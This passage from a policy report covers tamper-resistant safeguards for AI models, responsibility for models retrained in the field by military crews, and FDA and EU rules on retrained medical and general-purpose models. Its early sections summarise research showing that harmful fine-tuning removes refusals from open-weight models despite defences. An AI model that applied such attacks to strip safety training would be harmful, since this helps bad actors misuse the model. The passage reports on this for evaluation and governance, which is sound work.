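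Tamirisa and colleagues then found that restricted text had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary skills, and that a software bug had made their tests less varied than intended. After corrections, they report that TAR consistently withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning but gives variable results at 1,000.

Averages can hide such failures. A safeguard that holds in 26 of 28 tests has a good average, but an attacker needs only one of the other two. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a safeguard can withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model vendor could similarly promise, for example, that refusals survive 500 steps in its own retraining tool at the default settings, which would be more useful to a hospital than the word "tamper-resistant".

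### Evaluations in 2026

The broadest recent test confirms that these defences don't stop a determined attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. They gave the models' answers to harmful requests a harm score from 0 to 1, and kept only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test by at most a tenth. Every model could reach a harm score above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

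Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into each of three models. Four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models with safety training. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Newer defences have the same problem. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can misuse it without training it. In November, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem and said current safeguards typically fail.

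Few vendors publish results that a buyer could check. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Protection from honest mistakes

Most research on weights trained to resist modification assumes an attacker who will try many settings and keep the one that does the most harm. A ward clerk runs the retraining tool once or twice at its default settings and wants the model's refusals to survive. Protection that an expert can break might still keep the clerk from removing those refusals by accident.

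The direct evidence is mixed. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average harm score after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.35 for ordinary Llama 3 and 0.26 for a version protected by CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. This modest gain came without TAR's large loss of ability. The researchers searched 40 settings for each kind of training and reported the most harmful result, so a typical clerk would probably do less damage with either model.

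A weaker attack in the same study is closer to what might happen if a few bad answers slipped into an office's data by accident. It used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3. These results suggest that a lock can help against small accidents, though a vendor would have to test it on its own model.

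In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that retraining on harmless data could largely undo both TAR and RepNoise. An operator could therefore remove such protection without knowing it existed.

*TamperTest* describes a more useful way to test for accidents, which is to measure safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. A vendor could use these measurements to set the length of training in a no-code tool so that it stops before the refusal rate starts to fall.

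If the operator is willing to use the vendor's tool, safer training settings and a test before release are probably a better first choice than training the weights to resist modification. The settings and test don't reduce the original model's abilities, and the vendor can improve them later. Resistant weights add the most protection when the operator uses some other tool.

### Telling useful changes from harmful ones

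Useful and harmful fine-tuning use the same procedure and differ only in their training examples. The vendor therefore has to decide in advance which examples the model should resist, and hope that useful examples move the weights in different directions from harmful ones.

A simple calculation shows what happens when they don't. Let *c* be the cosine between the directions in which useful and harmful data would move the weights. If a lock blocked all movement in the harmful direction and nothing else, the share of useful progress left in a small first step would be

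share kept = 1 − *c*²

The operator keeps 96% of the progress with a cosine of 0.2, 64% with 0.6, and 19% with 0.9. Real locks are less exact, but the same conflict arises whenever useful data resemble forbidden data.

The published tests of useful fine-tuning mostly avoid that conflict. Tamirisa and colleagues tuned the biosecurity version of TAR on texts about economics, a subject far from biology, and its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7% with little return of restricted knowledge. They warn that the tuned model may perform poorly unless ordinary users keep restricted material out of their training data, which an infectious disease ward could hardly do.

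Deng and colleagues give the example of racial profiling from photographs of faces. With labelled data, SOPHON can block this task without blocking other tasks on the same photographs. Without labels, it blocks every classification task on faces. Blocking only the forbidden task is better for operators, but the vendor has to identify each forbidden task and label examples of it beforehand.

Even a narrow lock can't be used to tell a wrong label from a correct one. If one soldier labels a photograph of a truck "truck" and another labels it "launcher", the detector can learn either label, and nothing in its weights shows which is right. A vendor that blocked training on new launchers would prevent this mistake, but would also block the update that the crew needs. Such locks therefore offer little protection against bad labels, distorted outcome records or forgotten skills.

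### The cost in accuracy and adaptability

The methods differ widely in what they cost an honest customer.

| Method | Ability lost before any local change | Effect on later training |
|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | 3.4 points on the original image task | Blocks one task, or every task on one kind of image |
| TAR | 10.6 points of general knowledge on average | Economics training worked; restricted topics can spoil the result |
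| SEAM | Little, according to Wang and colleagues | Ordinary tasks worked; harmful data can ruin the model |
| Filtering before training | None found in unrelated subjects | Harmless training did not restore the removed knowledge |

TAR's average understates the damage. Qi and colleagues found that the corrected biosecurity version solved 4.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. It often gave garbled answers to questions as basic as "What is microbiology?" The biosecurity safeguard also weakened the model's refusals on other subjects, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test.

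A vendor can accept weaker resistance to modification in exchange for better general performance. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave blocking modification a quarter of its usual weight in training, the model's general knowledge score rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, compared with 67.3% for the original model. Its score on biosecurity questions after attacks also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%, which means the protection was weaker. The milder setting seems better for a hospital that worries more about accidents than attackers, but nobody has tested it with hospital data.

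Filtering has the best record so far, at least for a vendor that is about to train a new model anyway, but it may weaken the model's medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues list "pathogen" as one of their filter terms, so the stricter filter probably removed many ordinary papers on infection. Before choosing such a model, a hospital should test it on infectious disease as well as on general knowledge. If the gap is small, staff could supply the missing guidelines in the prompt instead of retraining the model, since filtered models can still use information in the prompt.

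## Responsibility for retrained models in armed forces

Suppose a drone crew retrains its launcher detector in the field, and the new version marks a farmer's truck as a launcher. The pilot trusts the detector and strikes the truck. The vendor, the official who bought the system, the testers, the commander and the crew all had a part in the strike. US military rules give most of them duties, but the testing rules mainly address procurement officials and test agencies, and leave gaps when the crew retrains the model.

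### Who decides and who answers

The vendor decides what the retraining tool can do and is accountable for it mainly through its contract. A programme manager, the official who manages a system's purchase and upkeep, decides whether units get the tool. An operational test agency judges how well the system works in realistic conditions. The commander decides whether to use the system on a mission, and the operator tags the images and may also choose the targets.

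The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces the text. The directive covers both armed drones that a person flies remotely and weapons that choose their own targets. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war. The commanders of US combatant commands must also use each weapon in a way that fits its testing, certification and approval. That duty is hard to apply when a crew has retrained the weapon's model since it was tested, certified and approved.

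A newer post could simplify the chain of responsibility. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's second name since September 2025) *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one official in charge of developing, buying, fielding and sustaining many drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots, except those in current major programmes. This official reports directly to the deputy secretary and would be a natural choice to decide which units may retrain their models.

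### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out how testers should evaluate AI-enabled systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the launcher detector does.

Test plans must specify when, how and how often the model is trained, including during testing. They must also identify the regression tests and other checks that accompany training, and track versions of the data and the model. The programme manager must plan how to update the AI as missions change and set the criteria that trigger new tests after the system enters service.

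The manual separates four datasets. Developers use a training set to fit the model and a validation set to adjust its settings. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the finished model the same way. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set. It must share no examples with the other three and should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. This separation keeps a developer from tuning a model to the test, but it assumes that the developer and the tester are different people.

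The testers must also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. Another provision states that training the same model on the same data can produce different results each time, so each crew's update needs its own test.

The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Pentagon planned to add them once test methods had matured. The manual therefore has no procedures for a headquarters that retrains a language model to summarise intelligence reports, even though such a model can start complying with requests it used to refuse or giving bad advice on subjects outside its training data.

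It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since changed or withdrawn the manual. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders the department to bring all relevant guidance into line with a policy of faster AI adoption. A programme office should check for a newer version before relying on the 2024 text.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

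The directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states and examine how the system behaves in each one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of what could change an operating state and so require new tests.

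That example is the Research Service's own. The 2023 directive defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, which seems to fit modes such as searching or tracking better than a change in what the detector recognises. A programme office could argue that a retrained detector has the same operating states as before, but it would have more trouble arguing that retraining doesn't change the system. Even so, the directive doesn't define "appropriate" testing, so the office could still choose a very light test.

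The rules also depend on what the drone does with a detection.

| Type of drone | Requirements after retraining |
|---|---|
| Unarmed scout | None under the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms |
| Armed drone whose pilot selects each target | Testing of the change and a legal review of the modification |
| Drone that attacks any launcher it finds | The same, plus a new senior review if the change goes well beyond what officials approved |

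In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the original approval. New paint on a known enemy launcher is a change in countermeasures, and a new kind of launcher is a change in targets. The directive has no numerical test for whether either change is substantial.

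The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but only at the request of one of four senior officials. A crew without a connection can't get that request made in time. The waiver doesn't cover the section on testing. Congress must receive notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, it may not cover a scout's retrained detector, even if the detector wrongly reports a launcher and another unit fires at the reported target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would cover a targeting network that assigns strikes by itself, but perhaps not a scout that only reports what it detects.

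### The 2026 revision

The same White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security, a law and policy site, described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it, so a unit could be working under rules that differ from the 2023 text.

The memorandum favours adaptation, allowing agencies to use AI that they have customised themselves and ordering new methods for testing and sustaining AI systems within 120 days. It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This restricts a vendor's ability to update a drone, but doesn't settle who inside the armed forces may approve a crew's own update.

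### A one-hour update

Suppose the enemy repaints its launchers while a crew has no link to its headquarters. The crew spends ten minutes collecting footage, 20 minutes tagging 120 images at ten seconds each, and 15 minutes retraining the model. It then has 15 minutes to meet the requirements before the next flight.

| Requirement | Can the crew meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test plan that covers field training | Only if the programme manager and testers wrote one beforehand |
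| Regression test on known targets | Yes, if the kit holds tagged footage of them |
| Independent test data | For old targets, with a sealed set, but not for the new paint |
| Records of data and model versions | Yes, if the kit keeps them automatically |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes, with a saved copy |
| Legal review of the modification | Only if a lawyer approved this type of change beforehand |
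| New senior review, if the weapon needs one | No |

The crew's main obstacle is finding independent examples of the new paint, since more frames of the same launcher would add almost nothing to the test. Computing time is less of a problem, because the kit could probably score several hundred stored images in a few minutes.

The rules give little guidance to a crew that has done all it can. The manual assigns its duties to procurement officials, programme managers and test organisations. It doesn't specify who should act as the independent tester when the same crew collects the data, trains the model and installs it. Neither the manual nor the 2023 directive sets a general limit on how much accuracy an update may lose or how long a crew may use it before an outside test, and neither has a general rule on whether the next crew may copy it.

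Programme managers could close much of this gap before a unit deploys by having testers evaluate the retraining procedure itself. Ordinary soldiers could use the kit to retrain a detector for 60 different targets, and the testers could check each result on data the soldiers had never seen. If all 60 updates were acceptable, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 20 similar updates would be unacceptable. The directive already gives a reason for such a trial, because it requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The trial would be expensive, and its result would hold only for conditions like those tested.

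### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which would oversee much of this work, is shrinking. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, calling some of its functions redundant. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

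The office mostly sets standards and approves test plans, while the services' own agencies run many of the tests. Some testers therefore remain after the cuts, but there are fewer people to notice that a plan omits field retraining. Under the directive, the office also directs the extra testing after a system change. If it has no time to do this, the programme that wants the update may end up deciding how much testing is enough.

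Under Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, a criterion for buying AI models is that the military can deploy new ones within 30 days of their public release. The aim is to keep soldiers from using models months behind the ones civilians have. But many of the newest public models are generative, so the manual's test procedures don't cover them.

Fast replacement also creates work for units that have tuned a model. An adapter depends on the weights it was trained with, so a unit that receives a new base model usually has to retrain its adapter and repeat the tests. If that takes ten days and the base model changes every month, the unit spends a third of its time with either an old model or an untested new one. A unit could reasonably skip some versions if the contract lets it keep using the old model.

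### The argument for speed

CSIS makes a strong case that slow updates are dangerous. It reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that most depend on a link that jamming can cut. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, started in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as front-line units asked for new functions. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia learns from every engagement.

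Delta is good evidence for letting soldiers influence what developers build, but weaker evidence on whether they should retrain a targeting model, because Delta mainly gathers and shares information. CSIS also overstates Russia's progress on autonomy, writing in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS's advice to experiment in training exercises, with systematic evaluation after each mission, conflicts less with the testing rules than its rhetoric suggests.

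The acceptable delay depends on how often updates go wrong. Suppose ten repainted launchers pass each day. The old detector finds four and a good update finds eight, but one update in five is bad and finds only two. On average, a crew that installs its update at once will find about 48 of the 70 launchers that pass in a week. A crew that first spends a day testing, and keeps the old model if the update fails, will find about 47. A crew that waits the whole week for approval will find 28.

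This example assumes that the test catches every bad update and that an untested bad one stays in use all week. It also leaves out false alarms, which would strengthen the case for testing because a strike on a farmer's truck is irreversible. With these numbers, the need for speed is a good reason to reject a week-long review but not to skip a one-day test.

### Critics of a faster process

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive left enough time to study the danger to US troops. He asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that follow a bad recommendation from targeting software. His question applies to field retraining because a crew that tags only enemy vehicles gives its model no examples of similar friendly ones.

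Others object that outsiders can see too little. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the US to make its weapon reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the June memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. The memorandum's clause on commanders is narrower than that summary implies. It holds them accountable for obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't settle who is responsible for a badly retrained detector.

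Directive 3000.09 requires tests of AI and of later changes, and Manual 5000.101 supplies much of the method. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This criticism is only partly fair, but it is stronger for generative models, which the manual does not cover.

### Does retraining require a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews of weapons, including modifications to existing ones.

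Article 36 doesn't mention retraining. One argument for a new review is that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and a weapon that relies on a detector can distinguish them only as well as the detector does. Lawyers who approved a weapon that wrongly flagged one civilian truck in 1,000 have not approved a retrained version that wrongly flags one in 50.

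The argument against a new review is that the weapon may still have the same purpose and warhead, and that the commander must take precautions in each attack anyway. If lawyers had to review every small update, they could delay urgent fixes or start approving updates without examining them properly.

A sensible rule would tie legal review to what the update changes. Retraining a detector to recognize a known launcher that has been repainted green probably needs no new review if the false-alarm rate stays within the limit that lawyers have accepted. Retraining it to find pickup trucks with mounted guns should require one, because those targets closely resemble civilian vehicles. Any change that lets the weapon choose targets without the pilot should also require one.

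Lawyers could approve the first kind of change in advance, specifying a list of vehicles and a maximum false-alarm rate. A cut-off crew could then update the model lawfully, but only if it could measure that rate. A crew whose kit lacked varied footage of civilian trucks could not show that the update met the limit.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 added provisions on legal reviews to the law on reporting to Congress about the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. These reports may reveal a pattern of weak reviews, but they will come too late to stop a particular update.

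### Britain and NATO

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it directly. Britain's military AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares these phrases with the US requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

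NATO's wording on responsibility is the most direct, but the practical difference is small. The Pentagon's ethical principles also state that its personnel remain responsible for developing and using AI. None of these statements specifies who is accountable when a sergeant tags the images, a captain approves the update and a pilot from another unit fires. In a joint operation, a British crew could receive a detector that an American crew had retrained, and each country might assume the other had reviewed it.

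### How everyone can have an excuse

In the farmer's truck case, the vendor can point out that its tool worked as described. The programme manager bought a tool that passed its tests, and the testers approved the original model. The commander saw a good score on the crew's own images, and the pilot relied on a detector the commander had cleared. All of these accounts can be true even though nobody checked whether the new version confused trucks with launchers.

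Adding reviewers can make a serious fault in a retrained model more likely to be missed. Suppose one reviewer has a 70% chance of catching the fault, and so misses it 30% of the time. Three reviewers who each independently have the same chance will all miss it about 3% of the time. But if each relaxes because two others are also checking, and the chance of catching the fault falls to 30%, they will all miss it about 34% of the time.

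The law of command responsibility may not cover honest tagging mistakes. It holds commanders liable when they knew or should have known about their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, and an honest tagging mistake is usually not a war crime. The state may still be responsible for an unlawful strike, but establishing that doesn't identify whose decision the unit needs to correct.

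### Named approvers and update logs

Requiring one named person to approve each update would make it harder for people to assume that somebody else had checked it. That person needs the power to reject the update, enough time to review it, and a comparison of how the old and new models perform on both launchers and civilian vehicles. Otherwise, the armed forces will have someone to blame without having made the update any safer. A captain with five minutes and a single accuracy figure can't judge whether a model has learned to recognise gravel instead of launchers.

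Logs would help investigators work out what happened. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The draft would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

In the case of the farmer's truck, a log could show whether anyone had tested the detector on civilian trucks, but not whether the commander should have insisted on that test. The central store of reports would be more useful to other crews, who could learn from it that updates trained on one stretch of road tend to fail elsewhere. But soldiers may hide near misses if reporting them counts against them, and the store will have limited use for studying retraining unless each report includes the model version.

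A clearer arrangement would attach one person or organisation to each decision before the unit deploys.

| Decision | Who should answer | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes units may make | Programme manager | Permitted targets, error limits and legal approval |
| Whether the tool works as described | Vendor | Tool version and known faults |
| Whether soldiers can retrain models reliably | Test agency | Results of trials with ordinary crews |
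| Whether to use this update now | Commander | Comparison with the old model and the reason for urgency |
| Whether the tags are honest and careful | Crew members who tagged the images | Images, tags and names |

Under this division, the programme manager would answer for the truck if the permitted changes didn't require a test on civilian vehicles. The commander would answer if the kit had shown a failed test and the commander had let the crew fly anyway. If the crew had followed its training and the kit had shown a pass, the people who designed and approved the procedure would be at fault, even though a soldier had pressed the button.

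## Responsibility for retrained models in hospitals and companies

A hospital or company that changes an AI model enough can take on the legal duties of the firm that made it. US military rules don't make clear who should check a crew's update, but civilian law has several tests for when responsibility shifts. Depending on the law, the test is whether the maker planned for the change, whether the change added risk, what the model is now for, or how much computing the change took.

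### Change control plans for medical devices

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products as devices before their makers can sell them, and a maker usually has to apply again before it makes a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker describe future changes in its application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

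A plan has three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 text describes in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

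Suppose the maker of an X-ray model expects hospitals to buy new portable scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners if the new version catches at least 90% of collapsed lungs on them and loses no more than 1 percentage point on older scanners. The plan would then permit the release of a version that catches 91% and loses half a point, but not one that catches 95% and loses 3 points, even if hospitals with portable scanners want it.

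The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining on the same kind of data, new sources of that data (such as another scanner model), and sometimes use in a particular patient group once the maker has enough data on it. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a collapsed-lung detector could not add tumour detection.

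Makers have begun to use such plans. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported in August on one cancer-planning product, apparently GE HealthCare's MIM Contour. The blog's term "self-updating" could mean that the software retrains itself in the clinic or that the company tests updates and sends them out. These arrangements would be very different for a hospital. It is unclear whether any authorised plan lets hospital staff do the retraining.

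The rules are still developing. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency plans to finish it by the end of fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency has so far issued only a discussion paper on devices built on generative models. It contains 26 questions, some about how the developer of a general model could file technical information for device makers to rely on, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

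### Updates that differ by site

The FDA accepts that one device may need different updates in different places. A maker's update plan must specify whether each change will reach every device or only some. The FDA calls changes to only some devices "local adaptations", and the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify them. The plan should also state how often updates will happen and whether software or people will carry them out. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that makers limit how far the model may change. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* confirms that the August 2025 version of the guidance still allows changes for a single site or patient.

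In principle, then, a maker could plan for a separate adapter at each hospital, but testing them all would be difficult. Under the FDA's definition, test data are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. Such data suit a product sold everywhere, but an adapter for one hospital also needs to be tested on that hospital's patients. With 200 hospitals and 300 test cases at each, the maker would need experts to label 60,000 cases, and a small hospital may not have 300 suitable patients. Where changing the decision threshold is enough, a range of thresholds that the maker has already tested would be much cheaper.

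The FDA addresses its guidance to manufacturers, and a hospital can't write a plan for a device it bought. A manufacturer could probably write a protocol in which hospital staff collect and label the images and a locked tool does the training and testing, since the guidance covers both automatic updates and those that involve human action. The manufacturer would still have to ensure that each hospital followed the protocol.

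### What happens outside the plan

If a maker departs from its authorised plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded". The maker then can't lawfully ship it across state lines, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker will probably need a new application before making a significant change outside the plan.

The rules are less clear when a hospital makes the change. FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) covers reusable devices that need maintenance or repair, and distinguishes servicing a device from remanufacturing it. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) reports that remanufacturing includes any act that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Retraining seems to fit that description. If a hospital's update cuts the share of collapsed lungs that a model detects from 90% to 80%,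 it has significantly changed the device's performance. But the guidance is mainly about physical upkeep, and the FDA might not apply it to a model's weights in the same way.

A hospital could also point to the exemption from manufacturer registration for licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* notes that many other FDA rules depend on registration. The exemption clearly helps a dentist who adjusts software in a single surgery, but its wording fits a group of 20 hospitals that installs the same retrained model everywhere much less well. JD Supra's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* warns that hospitals that build or deploy AI tools still trigger existing device obligations.

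Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the idea in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Until such a law exists, a hospital that wants to retrain a device should ask the vendor and the FDA first. This is slow, but far better than finding out after retraining that the hospital has become a manufacturer.

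### Devices that European hospitals make for themselves

EU law deals with hospitals more directly. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices without going through the full process for commercial products. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* lists the main conditions:

- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It has an appropriate quality management system.
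- It can justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the right level of performance.
- It gives information to the authorities on request and publishes a declaration about the device.

A hospital that retrains someone else's model can come under these rules. RAPS gives the example of software that reads the curves from a laboratory test for genetic material in plants, animals or people. A hospital trains the software further until it becomes especially good at reading one COVID-19 test. The claim that it can read that test is more specific than the original claim and requires better performance, so the change is significant and the hospital takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

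The condition about equivalent devices may be the hardest to meet. A hospital that retrains an X-ray model for its portable scanner needs evidence that the products on sale perform badly on that scanner's images. If another company's model already reads them well, the hospital should probably buy it, even if retraining would be cheaper. The ban on transfers also means that a hospital can't pass a useful adapter to a neighbouring hospital that belongs to a different legal entity, which limits the spread of good updates as well as bad ones.

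### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which is normally the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer, with fewer duties. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a deployer becomes the provider if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
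- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Putting its logo on a vendor's product can make a hospital responsible for that product, even if nobody has changed the model's weights. When responsibility arises from branding, a contract can divide the duties differently.

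A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial. This works much like an FDA plan. A vendor that assesses local retraining beforehand can let its customers retrain without making them providers.

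If the vendor has not planned for retraining, a hospital may not know whether it has become the provider under the Act. The Act has requirements on accuracy and data quality, so an update that makes a model less accurate for women could well affect compliance, but a hospital that checks only average accuracy might never notice the drop.

The new provider takes on the duties to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Before retraining a model, a hospital should settle whether the original provider will supply this information, because the hospital would struggle to document training data it has never seen.

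These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. The 2024 Act put medical devices in the second group.

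Systems on the market before those dates get a grace period, which under the 2024 text ends when a system's design changes significantly. A hospital that retrains an old model in 2029 could therefore bring it under the Act for the first time. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as large language models that can do many tasks, fall under a different rule, which the European Commission (2025) set out in guidelines. A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training.

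Ordinary tuning comes nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights once on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.00007% of the original compute. That is less than a millionth. The company would have to repeat the tuning 500,000 times to reach the threshold.

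A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The tuning run in the example would still need to be about 70,000 times larger to reach the lower threshold.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Guo and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. This uses far less compute than the compute threshold.

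The rule has a reasonable defence. If every small adjustment made an office a provider, thousands of offices would have to produce documents meant for the companies that train these models, and few could do it well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as deliberately high, so that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as indicative and the significance of the change as the core test, which might leave some room to act on a small change with serious effects.

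The compute rule also covers only the model. Article 25 applies to the system that an organisation buys or builds with the model, and has no compute threshold. A company can be far below the one-third compute threshold and still become the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the model for.

### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act covers duties towards regulators. Injured people can seek compensation partly through the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly counts software as a product. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

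Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Product Law Perspective (2026) points out that earlier products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new ones.

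Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, has the same liability as a manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification.

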